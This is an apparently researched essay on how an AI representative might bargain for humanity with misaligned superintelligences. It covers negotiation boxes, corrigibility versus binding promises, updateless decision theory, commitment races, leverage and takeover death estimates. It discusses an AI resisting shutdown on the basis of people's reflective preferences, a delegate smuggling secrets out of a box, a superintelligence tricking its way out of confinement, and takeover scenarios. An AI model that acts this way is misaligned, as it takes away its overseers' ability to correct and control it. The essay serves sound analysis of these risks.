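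This guarantee may do very little for humans. When A and B divide 10 units, giving everything to A is efficient, since B can't gain unless A loses. B is therefore guaranteed only 0, which is what B gets if the talks collapse. By the same reasoning, an outcome in which a superintelligence takes everything and no human survives is efficient if sparing humans would leave the superintelligence even slightly worse off. The method can keep both sides out of a ruinous war, but it doesn't protect a weak party from a settlement that leaves it with nothing.

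### Negotiating in a sealed box

The models so far assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. Real bargainers often have to reveal secrets to prove this to each other. *Agenda*, a 2026 essay on how humans might trade with partly misaligned AI systems, gives the example of an AI that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world, but would prefer to leave humans in peace in return for a fifth of the resources. To show that its threat is real, the AI would have to describe its plan, which its developers could then block. The developers may have defences that cut its chances to 5 percent, but describing those defences would help the AI get around them.

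The essay proposes a "negotiation box". Each side creates an AI delegate that it trusts and gives it the relevant secrets. The delegates negotiate in a secure environment and announce only the agreement, or that they failed to reach one. The two sides then destroy the box and wipe the delegates' memories. The developers' delegate could explain the defences to the AI's delegate, and the two could settle on a smaller share without either side learning the other's secrets.

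The result itself still reveals some information, as the essay acknowledges. An AI that asked for 20 percent and received 5 would learn that its plan had a serious flaw, but not where the flaw was.

The box would also require a lot of trust. The AI has to believe the box isn't a trap to make it confess. The essay suggests developers publicly promise never to use a fake box, and keep the promise consistently enough for the record to show up in the AI's training data. Humans have to believe the AI's delegate can't smuggle anything out, perhaps in the wording of the agreement. Both sides have to trust whoever built the box and erases its contents. Humans can't inspect a box a superintelligence built, and the superintelligence has reason to suspect a box humans built. If the two sides built it together, humans would again need a capable AI of their own to watch the work.

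Wiping the delegates' memories protects both sides' secrets but also destroys the evidence of how each delegate behaved. If the treaty were disappointing, humans couldn't tell whether their delegate had given in too early, taken a bribe, or got the best terms available. A sealed record that opened years later might help, if the secrets in it no longer mattered by then.

The box does not prevent stalemate either. Each principal could still send in a delegate with orders to refuse anything under 9. The delegates could at least show each other their orders without revealing them to anyone outside, but if neither was allowed to yield, they would leave without an agreement. If they did agree, the parties would still need another way to enforce the agreement.

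### When the representative does the wrong thing

Oesterheld and Conitzer set aside the main concern of principal-agent economics, which is that an agent may have interests of its own. But even a perfectly obedient agent can do harm if its orders are mistaken. B's order to refuse anything under 9 is based on the assumption that there are 10 units to divide and that A will settle for 1. If A can get 2 elsewhere, it will walk away and B will get nothing. Schelling warns that a bargainer may commit to a position that the other side cannot concede. Humans would be especially prone to this mistake, since they would be sending a representative partly because they couldn't judge such matters themselves. Setting a low minimum and rewarding the agent for each unit above it would give the agent less bargaining power but do less damage if humans have misjudged.

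An agent can also follow an order too literally. A representative told to accept any treaty under which humans survive and keep the Earth might sign one that leaves them the planet but takes the sunlight. The false payoff in the Demand Game carries a similar risk. A representative ordered to treat a harmless quarrel as a war might give up something valuable to avoid the quarrel, such as a province that the orders never mentioned.

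An agent may also come to care about reaching a deal more than about its terms. Suppose a representative gets 1 unit for any signed treaty, plus a tenth of whatever humans receive. The counterpart offers humans 4 units. Holding out would raise the offer to 6 but carries a 20 percent risk that the talks collapse and everyone gets nothing.

| | Humans' average | Representative's average |
|---|---|---|
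| Sign now | 4 | 1.4 |
| Hold out | 4.8 | 1.28 |

Humans would rather hold out, but the representative signs. Without the signing fee, it would average 0.4 by signing and 0.48 by holding out, so it would also prefer to hold out.

An AI representative's aims could diverge from its principals' even if nobody pays it a fee. It might learn to want signatures if its developers trained it on thousands of practice negotiations and counted each signed treaty as a success, or to enjoy refusing if they rewarded toughness instead. Schelling describes how such a divergence can be useful. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it represents, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A representative with many future treaties to negotiate might be firmer than its principals for the same reason, though it might also sacrifice their interests in one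 negotiation to look firm in the next.

Humans could keep the right to reject a treaty, but this wouldn't fully correct for a representative that was too eager to sign. A counterpart that detected this eagerness in the representative's weights could make a poor offer and wait. By the time humans saw the treaty, they might have to choose between those terms and no treaty.

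## Human control against binding promises

Besides the right to reject a treaty, humans might want to keep the power to shut their representative down, replace it or change its goals after it has signed. Each of these powers gives a counterpart a reason to doubt the representative's promises. But if the representative keeps a promise against the humans' wishes, they have to that extent lost control of it.

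### Merging with a system that humans can edit

The conflict is sharpest when two AI systems merge. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AI systems to coordinate far more cheaply than humans do, for example by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much a system wants it. Suppose the representative uses a function *H*, which tracks human interests, and a staple-maker uses a function *S*. The merged system picks whatever outcome has the highest value of

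*wH* + (1 − *w*)*S*,

where the weight *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the two sides agree on. With equal weights, it might face these options:

| Plan | Value to humans | Value to the staple-maker | Merged system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans' favourite | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Staple-maker's favourite | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Shared plan | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The merged system chooses the shared plan. Both sides get 7, which is better than the average of 5 each would get by tossing a coin for control.

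Now suppose the representative was corrigible, so humans can still edit its half of the formula after the merger. If they triple every number in *H*, the scores become 15, 5 and 14. The merged system switches to the humans' favourite plan, and the staple-maker gets nothing. A later government might make this change in good faith, having decided that the original numbers undervalued human interests. A shutdown switch would be just as bad for the staple-maker, because it would let humans switch off both halves.

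If the staple-maker thinks humans will make such an edit with probability *r*, merging is worth 7(1 − *r*) to it. That beats the coin toss only if *r* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. The merger is supposed to be permanent, but a 1 percent chance of an edit each year raises *r* above that limit within 34 years.

Dai concludes that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible *in the same way*. Two systems that answer to the same committee could still merge and go on answering to it. Two rival governments could also agree on joint control of their systems before merging them. But a staple-making AI that answers to nobody has no reason to accept a human committee's control.

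The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could live safely among far more capable robots, as retirees live in a foreign country, because the robots would use the same laws to keep peace among themselves. Dai replies that systems able to merge wouldn't need such laws. A corrigible representative that stayed out of the merger would then lack that protection too.

Merging is the most demanding kind of agreement, though, because it commits each side's entire future to the compromise. A promise not to attack commits much less. Under Dai's argument, a corrigible representative could therefore still make narrower deals, unless its counterparts merge with each other first and no longer need such deals.

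### Control on reflection

Humans might not need a working off switch to count as being in control. Dai discussed this in 2019 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of the FairBot paper, in a conversation about whether aligned AI systems could keep up with unaligned ones. Dai argued that a corrigible AI has to respect its user's mistakes, while an unaligned rival can exploit them. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program, who can see the program getting into better positions but can only respond by letting a program of their own choose all their moves.

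Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind. Rather than tell the AI to start a car company, a user would tell it to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. Better still, the user would tell it to gather flexible influence, meaning resources and power that can later serve many ends. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of using narrow wishes to argue that the approach was safe and broad ones to argue that it was competitive.

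Christiano used "preferences" to mean preferences *on reflection*, roughly what people would want if they had thought the matter through under good conditions. He said only this reading made sense, because users often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation.

Dai pointed out that this was far from corrigibility in the original sense. If Christiano's AI concluded that you would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it would resist your attempt to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people's reflective preferences might favour an AI that isn't corrigible, and said we may want to enforce corrigibility anyway as a safeguard. But he also thought that if a well-calibrated AI decided not to be corrigible, we should expect it to be right on average. Dai wasn't reassured, because the AI would also have to learn how people ought to reflect and whose reflection to follow, and he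 saw no strong reason to expect it to get these right.

A staple-maker would refuse to partner with a representative that obeys the switch. A representative that follows reflective preferences could merge if humans would approve of the merger on reflection, and it could then ignore their later orders to withdraw. The staple-maker would still have to predict what humans would conclude on reflection, which is hard because, as Christiano admits, no definition of reflection settles the right answer. Humans would be in a worse position than the staple-maker, because they would have only the representative's word that they would, on reflection, approve of a merger they were now trying to stop. Knowing that the representative is right on average would also reassure them less when there is only one merger and nobody can undo it.

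### Giving up control over some things

Humans could instead keep general control of the representative but give up control over particular promises. A *limited mandate* would let the representative make binding promises only about listed subjects, such as territory or weapons. Humans could still retrain it, replace it or change its aims in every other respect. A limited mandate works better for a promise never to attack, which still holds if the representative is shut down, than for open-ended cooperation, because nobody can list in advance everything a joint project might require.

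Under *ratification*, the representative negotiates a deal that binds no one until humans approve it. The great advantage is that humans actually consent. But this puts the counterpart at a disadvantage, because it has shown what it would accept while humans can still walk away or ask for more. The counterpart could respond by offering worse terms or insisting on the same freedom for itself.

One proposal would let every party revoke its commitment for a fixed period after announcing it. At the end of the period, each party would confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make that decision depend on what the others had decided. Parties that had announced incompatible demands would have a chance to notice before their commitments became binding. The proposal concedes that the delay would create races of its own.

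Humans could also *stake resources*, keeping the power to break a promise but forfeiting something valuable if they use it. In the merger above, editing their half of the formula raises humans' payoff from 7 to 10, a gain of 3, while the staple-maker loses 7. A stake worth slightly more than 3 would deter the edit, but it would take a stake worth 7 to compensate the staple-maker. Humans get only 7 from the shared plan, so they would have to pledge all of it. Someone also has to hold the stake, and a superintelligence that held it might keep it.

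A stake also deters people only while they value what they would lose. It is therefore least reliable in the case that worries the counterpart most, in which a later generation comes to want very different things. That generation may break the promise and give up the stake.

### Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

The opposite danger is a representative that keeps its promises too well. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an imaginary being that always tells the truth and can predict what you would do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega will never return, and paying now gets you nothing.

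Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega's prediction needn't be perfect. If it is right with probability *p*, whichever policy you have, paying is the better policy as long as *p* is above 50.5 percent. But once you know that the coin came up tails, paying just costs you $100.

Decision theories differ on whether an agent should pay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent using causal decision theory refuses, because it considers only what its choice causes. An agent using evidential decision theory, which considers anything the choice is evidence for, also refuses. An agent using updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced, pays because it follows the policy that looked best before the coin landed, even after seeing the result.

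The updateless answer looks better in a variant where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who refuses because the other result didn't happen ends up with nothing. In Nesov's version, only people in the heads world gain from the policy, and the person Omega asks to pay is in the tails world.

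A representative could easily face a similar choice. Suppose humans and the staple-maker are equally likely to discover a decisive technology. Their AI systems might each follow a policy of leaving a fifth of all resources to the loser if the loser would have done the same. Suppose also that humans care most about having enough to survive and flourish, so their payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans discover it | Staple-maker discovers it | Average for humans |
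|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 98 | 80 | 89 |
| Neither shares | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Before the discovery, agreeing to share is much better for humans. Suppose humans then make the discovery, and their representative starts handing a fifth of everything to a defeated staple-maker, which can offer nothing in return. A new government, elected by people who never faced the risk, orders the representative to stop.

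If the representative obeys, a staple-maker that could predict this had no reason to follow the sharing policy, and humans are back to an average of 50. If it refuses, it gives away its principals' property against their express wishes. Making the representative updateless isn't enough to get the 89, because the counterpart must also predict the humans who control the representative. Corrigibility therefore causes the same problem here as in merging.

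Humans would have to ratify the policy before they learn which world they live in, so a vote held only when the payment is due comes too late to help. Nesov notes that a person who knew about Omega's game in advance could similarly commit by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they failed to pay the $100. But in his story, nobody hears about the game until the coin has landed.

### Whose beliefs count, and from when?

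An updateless representative needs a *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before the information arrived. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of one half in Nesov's calculation comes from. That figure is easy to accept because Omega said the coin was fair, but nobody will supply a probability that a staple-maker, and not humanity, would win control of the future.

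Anyone who gave heads less than about a 1 percent chance would refuse the deal even before the toss. If the representative's prior for heads is 50 percent and its principals would have put it at half a percent, the representative will pay for a deal they would never have made.

The prior also has to cover what kinds of counterpart exist. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability *q* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *q*) and refusing is worth 10,000*q*, so refusing is better once *q* exceeds about one third. No-mega is far-fetched, but a real representative would have to guess how many counterparts reward generosity and how many reward stubbornness.

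The date of the beliefs the representative uses is just as important. A representative that used the beliefs humans had in 2026 would keep bargains about anything still uncertain in 2026. If it used a much earlier standpoint, when it was uncertain whether humans would evolve, it might owe something to creatures that could have existed in their place. The further back the prior goes, the more possible parties the representative has reason to give something to, and the less it resembles an agent of the people who built it.

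The moment when humans ratify the policy seems to be the most defensible starting point. The representative would keep bargains that looked good at that moment and ignore offers based on coin flips already settled by then. Humans would miss some deals, but they would at least have agreed to the risks while they still had a chance of winning.

Would it be enough that humans *would have* agreed if asked? Another of Nesov's readers imagined a promotion that sells $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize. The seller's van reaches your house while you are out, when only two tickets remain and one of them is the winner. Your neighbour buys one for you, it loses, and he asks you for the $100. The ticket was worth an expected $5,000 when he bought it, and several readers thought you should pay him back. One reply was that paying him also preserves a friendship, a reason that doesn't apply to Omega.

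The neighbour's case for repayment is fairly good because he did you a favour that almost anyone would have wanted. It would be weaker if he had pledged your house, or if you had told him never to gamble for you. A representative that gave away a fifth of everything based on hypothetical consent would be closer to pledging the house. Even actual consent doesn't fully solve the problem, since the people who ratify a policy may be long dead when payment is due. Constitutions and public debts also bind later generations, but those generations can usually amend or default on them, whereas an updateless promise is valuable because they can't back out of it.

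### Trades with parties that nobody can meet

Acausal trade is the extreme case of this problem. Two parties that can never communicate, exchange goods, or otherwise affect each other cooperate by predicting each other. For example, a civilization here might make something that distant aliens value because it predicts that those aliens will make something the civilization values if, and only if, it does its part.

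Humans can't conduct acausal trades themselves, because they can't make their choices depend on those of minds they can't predict. Participants in one discussion of the idea concluded that, if humans solved alignment, an aligned AI successor would do the trading. An acausal trader for humanity therefore depends on solving alignment even more directly than an ordinary representative does.

The discussion concerned a kind of insurance. Suppose humans are willing to give up a millionth of their resources in worlds where they survive, in exchange for a trillionth in worlds where an unaligned AI would otherwise kill them. In a world where alignment succeeded, the successor would make things that unaligned AI systems in other worlds want. Those systems would predict this and spare the humans in their own worlds, leaving them a small share of resources.

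The objections are mostly practical. The worlds that need rescuing may fail for the same reasons, which would leave few survivors to rescue the rest. Other traders may offer more for the same resources. The successor would also have to work out which unaligned systems exist and what they want, and a sceptic in the discussion argued that the offers would mostly miss their targets. That is a guess about events nobody will ever observe, as is another participant's estimate that humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving misalignment to a substantial extent through this sort of insurance if it doesn't survive in a way that uses fewer resources.

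People in the surviving world would pay for this insurance to benefit people in other worlds. The payers already know that they survived, so they are in the same position as someone whom Omega asks to pay after the coin lands tails. They also couldn't check that the trading partner existed or kept its side of the bargain, so they couldn't tell if their representative had invented the whole arrangement. A limited mandate makes more sense here than in most negotiations. Humans could decide how they felt about paying for other people's rescue, approve a budget of a millionth of their resources, and forbid the successor to exceed it.

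One writer on acausal trade thinks that deals between particular pairs of civilizations matter less than norms that many civilizations could work out by reasoning. One likely norm is not entering someone else's territory without consent. Humans can take part in working out such norms more directly than in making deals, since moral philosophy already resembles that work. But the writer strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't follow the norms automatically, so humans would still need somebody to defend them.

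### Racing to make promises first

If binding promises are useful, a representative may want to make them as early as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this temptation could lead to disaster. It considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents give in to credible threats, because giving in is then their best option, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless both drivers do it at once.

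A commitment counts as early if the agent makes it before learning, or working out, what others have committed to, regardless of clock time. An agent that thinks carefully about its rivals may discover that one has already committed, and then has to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very much. Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once.

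His main example involves two AI systems that both want to be fair. Early on, each commits to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. But they define fairness differently, and when they meet many years later, their commitments force them into war.

Economists have several definitions of a fair split. Suppose A and B can each get at most 10, and B can get 10 as long as A takes no more than 5. Beyond that, each extra unit for A reduces B's gain by two. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 6.7 each. If A has committed to punishing anyone who denies it 6.7, and B to punishing anyone who denies it 10, each sees the other as a bully.

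An aligned representative could make this mistake as easily as any other system. Kokotajlo says that if a well-meaning AI ended up in fights with many other value systems, we would wish we had built a paperclip-maker instead. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he once resolved to be updateless after first hearing of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

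Yudkowsky thinks such races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and you think an equal split is fair. If the other player demands $6, you accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better by asking for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help, because you respond the same way to a demand for $6 no matter when the other player committed to it.

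This policy is hard to apply when refusal means extinction. If a superintelligence demands 9 of the 10 units, a representative following Yudkowsky's rule would have to refuse with a probability of at least 44 percent. Most humans would presumably prefer one unit to that chance of dying, and would order the representative to accept. If the superintelligence can foresee that order, it will demand 9.

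The rule also assumes that the two sides agree on what is fair. Soto objected that an opponent could adopt a rule that punishes you for having the wrong idea of fairness, and he saw no reason why most superintelligences should share Yudkowsky's. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, reported little progress and wasn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

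### What updatelessness leaves unsolved

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that being updateless isn't enough to ensure that superintelligences avoid these conflicts. He sees a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. In Chicken, a driver who watches the other and swerves when necessary never crashes, but if the other driver knows this, he can drive straight and win every time. A driver who commits to going straight can't be exploited this way, but crashes if the other has made the same commitment.

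Soto argues that an agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is still following its prior. The same applies to knowledge that an agent gains by thinking. For example, Omega could bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, which would give an agent some reason not to calculate it.

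Commenting on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky said that an updateless agent has no reason to fear learning anything, because it responds to each piece of information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said he had exaggerated for illustration. But the earlier self, which knows less, still has to decide which information should affect which actions. Two updateless agents with different priors may decide differently and crash.

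Another commenter suggested being updateless about observations, such as how a coin landed, while always acting on the results of calculation. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, which should make commitment races much less intense. The commenter accepted that the agent would miss some profitable deals. Soto worried that other agents might not show the same restraint and could exploit those that did.

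Soto also suggests why heavily updateless systems might be rare. A gambler who stakes everything on the bet with the best average return occasionally does very well, but usually goes broke sooner than one who bets a modest fraction of their money each time. Staking everything on an early prior is similarly risky. But agents that always adapt may lose their resources to bullies, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will coordinate easily as soon as they exist.

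His argument covers every possible prior, and real systems might do much better than the worst case. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to handle these conflicts at least as well as human societies do, partly because they could postpone thinking about other agents' threats until they had found good bargaining strategies. Dai asked why AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them should do better than humans, who often give in to threats. Kokotajlo agreed that systems that defer to humans would perform at roughly a human level, and said that they account for a good part of the risk of really nasty conflict he sees.

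A corrigible representative is one that humans can correct or override. If humans decide how it answers each threat, it will give in about as often as they do. If they let it decide, they have to fix its prior or its idea of fairness before anyone understands the consequences.

Some commitments still seem safe to make early. Soto gives the example of safe Pareto improvements, described above. Humans could ratify a commitment to these without first deciding what division would be fair or whose prior is right. They could choose a bargaining strategy later, once they or AI systems working for them understood the problem better.

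## Whether a seat at the table brings leverage

Suppose humans have built an aligned representative that counterparts can verify and that can bind itself to a treaty. Its counterparts would know a deal with it would hold, but they would still need a reason to offer it anything.

Suppose the paperclip-maker, the staple-maker and humanity's representative are bargaining over usable energy. The two superintelligences can produce 100 units if they cooperate, and none of the three can produce any alone. The parties can divide the energy however they like. The representative's share depends on how much it adds to what the other two can produce.

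| | Total without the representative | Total with it | Representative's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| It adds a little | 100 | 102 | 0.67 |
| Nothing happens without its consent | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

These shares follow from the Nash bargaining solution, with each party's gain measured from the disagreement point. When the parties can transfer value freely, each gets what it would have had without a three-way deal, plus an equal part of whatever that deal adds. In the first row, the two superintelligences would have split 100 between themselves, so including the representative adds nothing. The three-way deal adds 2 in the second row and all 100 in the last, and the representative gets a third of the added value in each case.

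With three parties, it isn't always obvious what would happen if they don't all agree, since any two might make their own deal. Cooperative game theory therefore starts from what every possible coalition could get on its own. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes two of its main tools.

The *Shapley value* gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join a coalition one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. In the second row, the representative adds 2 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 0.67. The Shapley value matches the Nash solution in all three rows.

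The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. In the first row, the representative must get 0, because if it got even 1, the other two would share 99 and could do better by leaving. In the second row, it can get anything from 0 to 2. In the last row, no smaller group can produce anything, so every division is in the core, including one that gives the representative nothing.

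Serrano treats the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, by which those who contribute more should get more. The representative's share of zero in the first row is therefore a prediction. Its one-third share in the last row is only what would be fair, and superintelligences might not care about fairness.

The representative's honesty and readable code may help it collect a share, but in these calculations the size of that share depends on what the others would lose by leaving it out.

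### Resources and labour

Humans start out owning nearly everything, but their leverage is limited by the losses involved in seizing their resources, however much those resources are worth. Suppose humans hold 10 units and two superintelligences hold another 100 between them. If the superintelligences can seize the humans' resources in a war that destroys 4 units, they end up with 106 without any deal. They would therefore give up at most 4 units to avoid the war, and an equal three-way split of the units saved leaves humans with 1.33. The losses from such a war could fall quickly as AI systems improve, which would reduce human leverage further.

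The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he argues that even a misaligned superintelligence too strong for any government to punish might leave humans with a lot, because it wants them to keep producing. In one of his models, it chooses between taking everything at once and taxing humans every year. For example, taking everything might yield 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while taxing yields 40 every year. The later yields from taking everything are low because people who expect to lose everything produce little. With these numbers, the superintelligence taxes if it values next year's income at least two thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects it to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan.

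Competition among superintelligences would also help humans. If humans could move their productive capacity to a rival's territory, each superintelligence would have to limit what it took from them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, can't leave, and face a short-sighted superintelligence.

All this depends on human output staying valuable. If the superintelligence could replace the people with machines that yielded 60 a year on the same land, it would gain more by taking everything than by taxing them every year, however patient it was. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence might be better than humans at making zinc but still leave the work to them, because its computing power is worth more on interstellar engineering. But it could build simple machines to make zinc, and humans need land, food and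 energy that those machines might use better. Even where the argument works, it may not protect much that humans care about. Thompson accepts that a rational slave-owner would have the same incentives, and would keep slaves healthy because they produce more.

Humans might also refuse to work. Thompson adapts a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, in which people produce only enough to live on, so that there is little to steal. A superintelligence that wants more has to pay in advance. A representative could help by organising the strike and negotiating the payment. But a superintelligence that can do without human goods has no reason to pay. In the model, it ignores humans, who live at subsistence level, but a real one might want their land.

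Knowledge is harder to use as leverage, because a secret loses its bargaining value once the other side has seen it, and a superintelligence may be able to work it out or read it from a scanned brain. The representative's own skills may be more useful. If it could raise the total value from 100 to 102 by doing some job especially well, the other parties would want its help. An aligned representative would do the job only if humans benefited, so its skill would give them leverage, whereas a disloyal one would keep the reward for itself.

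### A veto

A veto gives humans far more leverage than a small contribution does, but they need some way to enforce it. The usual suggestion is to keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer and release it only in return for a share of the universe. Sceptics reply that it would trick its way out, or that humans couldn't tell whether it would hand over that share once it was free.

Even if humans could solve both problems, they would still face competition. One participant in a discussion of this plan imagines that humans hold the paperclip-maker and demand half of everything, while a careless developer is about to release the staple-maker. The two systems, predicting each other, could settle on three quarters for paperclips and one quarter for staples. The paperclip-maker would then turn down the humans' offer and wait for the staple-maker's release, because it would get three quarters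 instead of half. The staple-maker would get a quarter instead of nothing. Whatever share the humans demand, the two systems can find a split that suits them both better. A real veto would therefore have to cover every superintelligence that anyone might release.

The representative's share also depends on how well the superintelligences do while they wait for a deal. If each can get 30 without one, the deal adds only 40, and the Nash solution gives the representative 13.3 instead of 33.3. The equal third also depends on counting humans as one party, since two human representatives with separate vetoes would get half between them.

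### Holding the balance between rivals

A weak party can have a lot of leverage when two strong ones are evenly matched. Suppose the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker each have 49 percent of all military strength, the representative has 2 percent, and any coalition with more than half can take all 100 units. Any two parties can win together, so the representative's Shapley value is a third of the units.

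Serrano uses a game with this structure to show that the core can be empty. If the superintelligences agree to take 50 each, the representative can offer the paperclip-maker 60 and keep 40. The staple-maker can then offer the representative 50 and keep the other 50, and the counteroffers can continue without end. The representative might finish with a large share or with nothing.

The representative's prospects are worse if fighting is destructive. Suppose the two superintelligences can exclude humans without a fight, but a war between them would destroy 60 units, so the representative and one ally would win only 40. Stable divisions now exist, but they all give the representative nothing, even though its Shapley value is 13.3. Its presence would still help keep the peace by limiting what each superintelligence can demand, since the other could get up to 40 by allying with the representative.

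The position is also fragile. If the paperclip-maker's strength rises from 49 to 51 percent, it no longer needs an ally. If the two superintelligences merge, the representative has nobody to side with.

### Threats

Serrano notes that basic coalition models assume outsiders can't stop a coalition from getting what it can produce. A representative capable of sabotage might be able to. If it could cut the others' output from 100 to 70, they would lose 30 by leaving it out, and an equal three-way split of that amount would give it 10.

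But the representative would have to be willing to carry out its threat of sabotage. If the sabotage would also destroy the systems that keep humans alive, a representative that cared about humans would rather get nothing than go through with it, and a counterpart that could read its code would know this. A representative of the staple industry wouldn't have this problem. Humans could bind their representative to carry out the threat anyway, at the risk of dying if the counterpart refused to give in. Some superintelligences might also have a policy of ignoring threats, since giving in to one invites more. To influence such a system, humans would have to be ready to carry out a threat even when they knew it had failed.

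Caring about humans also makes the representative easier to threaten. Suppose the two superintelligences have merged and are dividing 100 units with the representative, and each side gets 0 if talks fail. The Nash solution gives each side 50. If the merged system can credibly threaten to leave humans at -40 when talks fail, the disagreement point moves and the humans' share falls to 30. The threat wouldn't work on a representative that didn't care what happened to humans.

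### Is human survival cheap enough to need no leverage?

The game so far assumes that the superintelligences don't care about humans. Even slight concern might lead them to spare humans if doing so takes almost no resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping humans only as uploads (minds copied onto computers) might take about a trillionth. Other estimates in the debate go as high as a millionth.

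Survival might take only a billionth of everything, so a little leverage could also be enough to secure it. The representative that raised the total from 100 to 102 got about 0.65 percent of everything, more than six million times that share.

The *Notes* put the chance that AI systems would have some small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 percent, either because they care slightly or because somebody else would reward them for it. The motive might still not be enough, for three reasons:

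- The AI systems might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems expensive.
- They might be racing each other, so that none can afford to slow down alone.
- They might simply never get round to such a small priority.

After allowing for these, the *Notes* estimate about a 70 percent chance that small motives exist and are enough. But AI systems might also kill people to seize power, before they are secure enough to be generous. Overall, the *Notes* estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. They describe the subject as very speculative, and their author later became somewhat more pessimistic about deaths from industrial expansion.

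In *The Sun is big...*, Yudkowsky thinks that needing only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources is a poor reason to hope it will spare us. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to let that much through is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he doesn't send people $77 just because he could. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar calculation. The commenter says that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including not killing people they mostly don't care about.

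The disagreement is largely about what it means for an AI to care slightly about humans. A critic of the *Notes* gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Similarly, suppose an AI can reach a trillion stars, and sparing humans costs a billionth of them, or a thousand stars. If it values human survival as much as one star, humans die. If it is willing to spend a billionth of whatever it owns on them, they live. The *Notes* refers to the second kind of caring and describes it as fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Critics answer that humans are only one example, and that minds with a different history may not share this restraint.

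A superintelligence that cares slightly about humans might also treat them in ways they would hate, such as keeping them in storage or running the Earth as a zoo. If such a system were mildly inclined to listen, a representative could help even without leverage by explaining what humans want. The representative could also help when several superintelligences are racing, by proposing that they all accept the same short delay so that none falls behind.

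A seat at the table would be much less useful during the takeover. An AI system that isn't yet dominant has to worry that humans will launch missiles or build a rival to it. Being able to do these things gives humans leverage, but it also gives the AI a reason to kill them quickly.

### Protecting the weak as insurance

A superintelligence with no concern for humans might still protect them because it could one day be the weaker party. In the short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), two star systems are a thousand light years apart, and a superintelligence that arises in one can't know whether a stronger one already exists in the other. The two possible superintelligences therefore reach an acausal agreement that whichever turns out stronger will protect the other's values, unless doing so would be extremely inconvenient.

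This agreement covers only superintelligences, but humans could be protected by a more general rule that each party should treat weaker parties as well as they treated those weaker still. Suppose a civilization gets 2 if it treats a weaker neighbour well and 3 if it exploits it. If it later meets a stronger civilization that follows the rule, it gets another 2 if it treated the neighbour well and 0 if it didn't. By exploiting the neighbour, it gains 1 now but risks losing 2 later, so it behaves well if it thinks such a meeting is more than 50 percent likely. If it gives up only a billionth as much by sparing the weak as it would lose by being exploited, even a tiny chance of such a meeting is enough.

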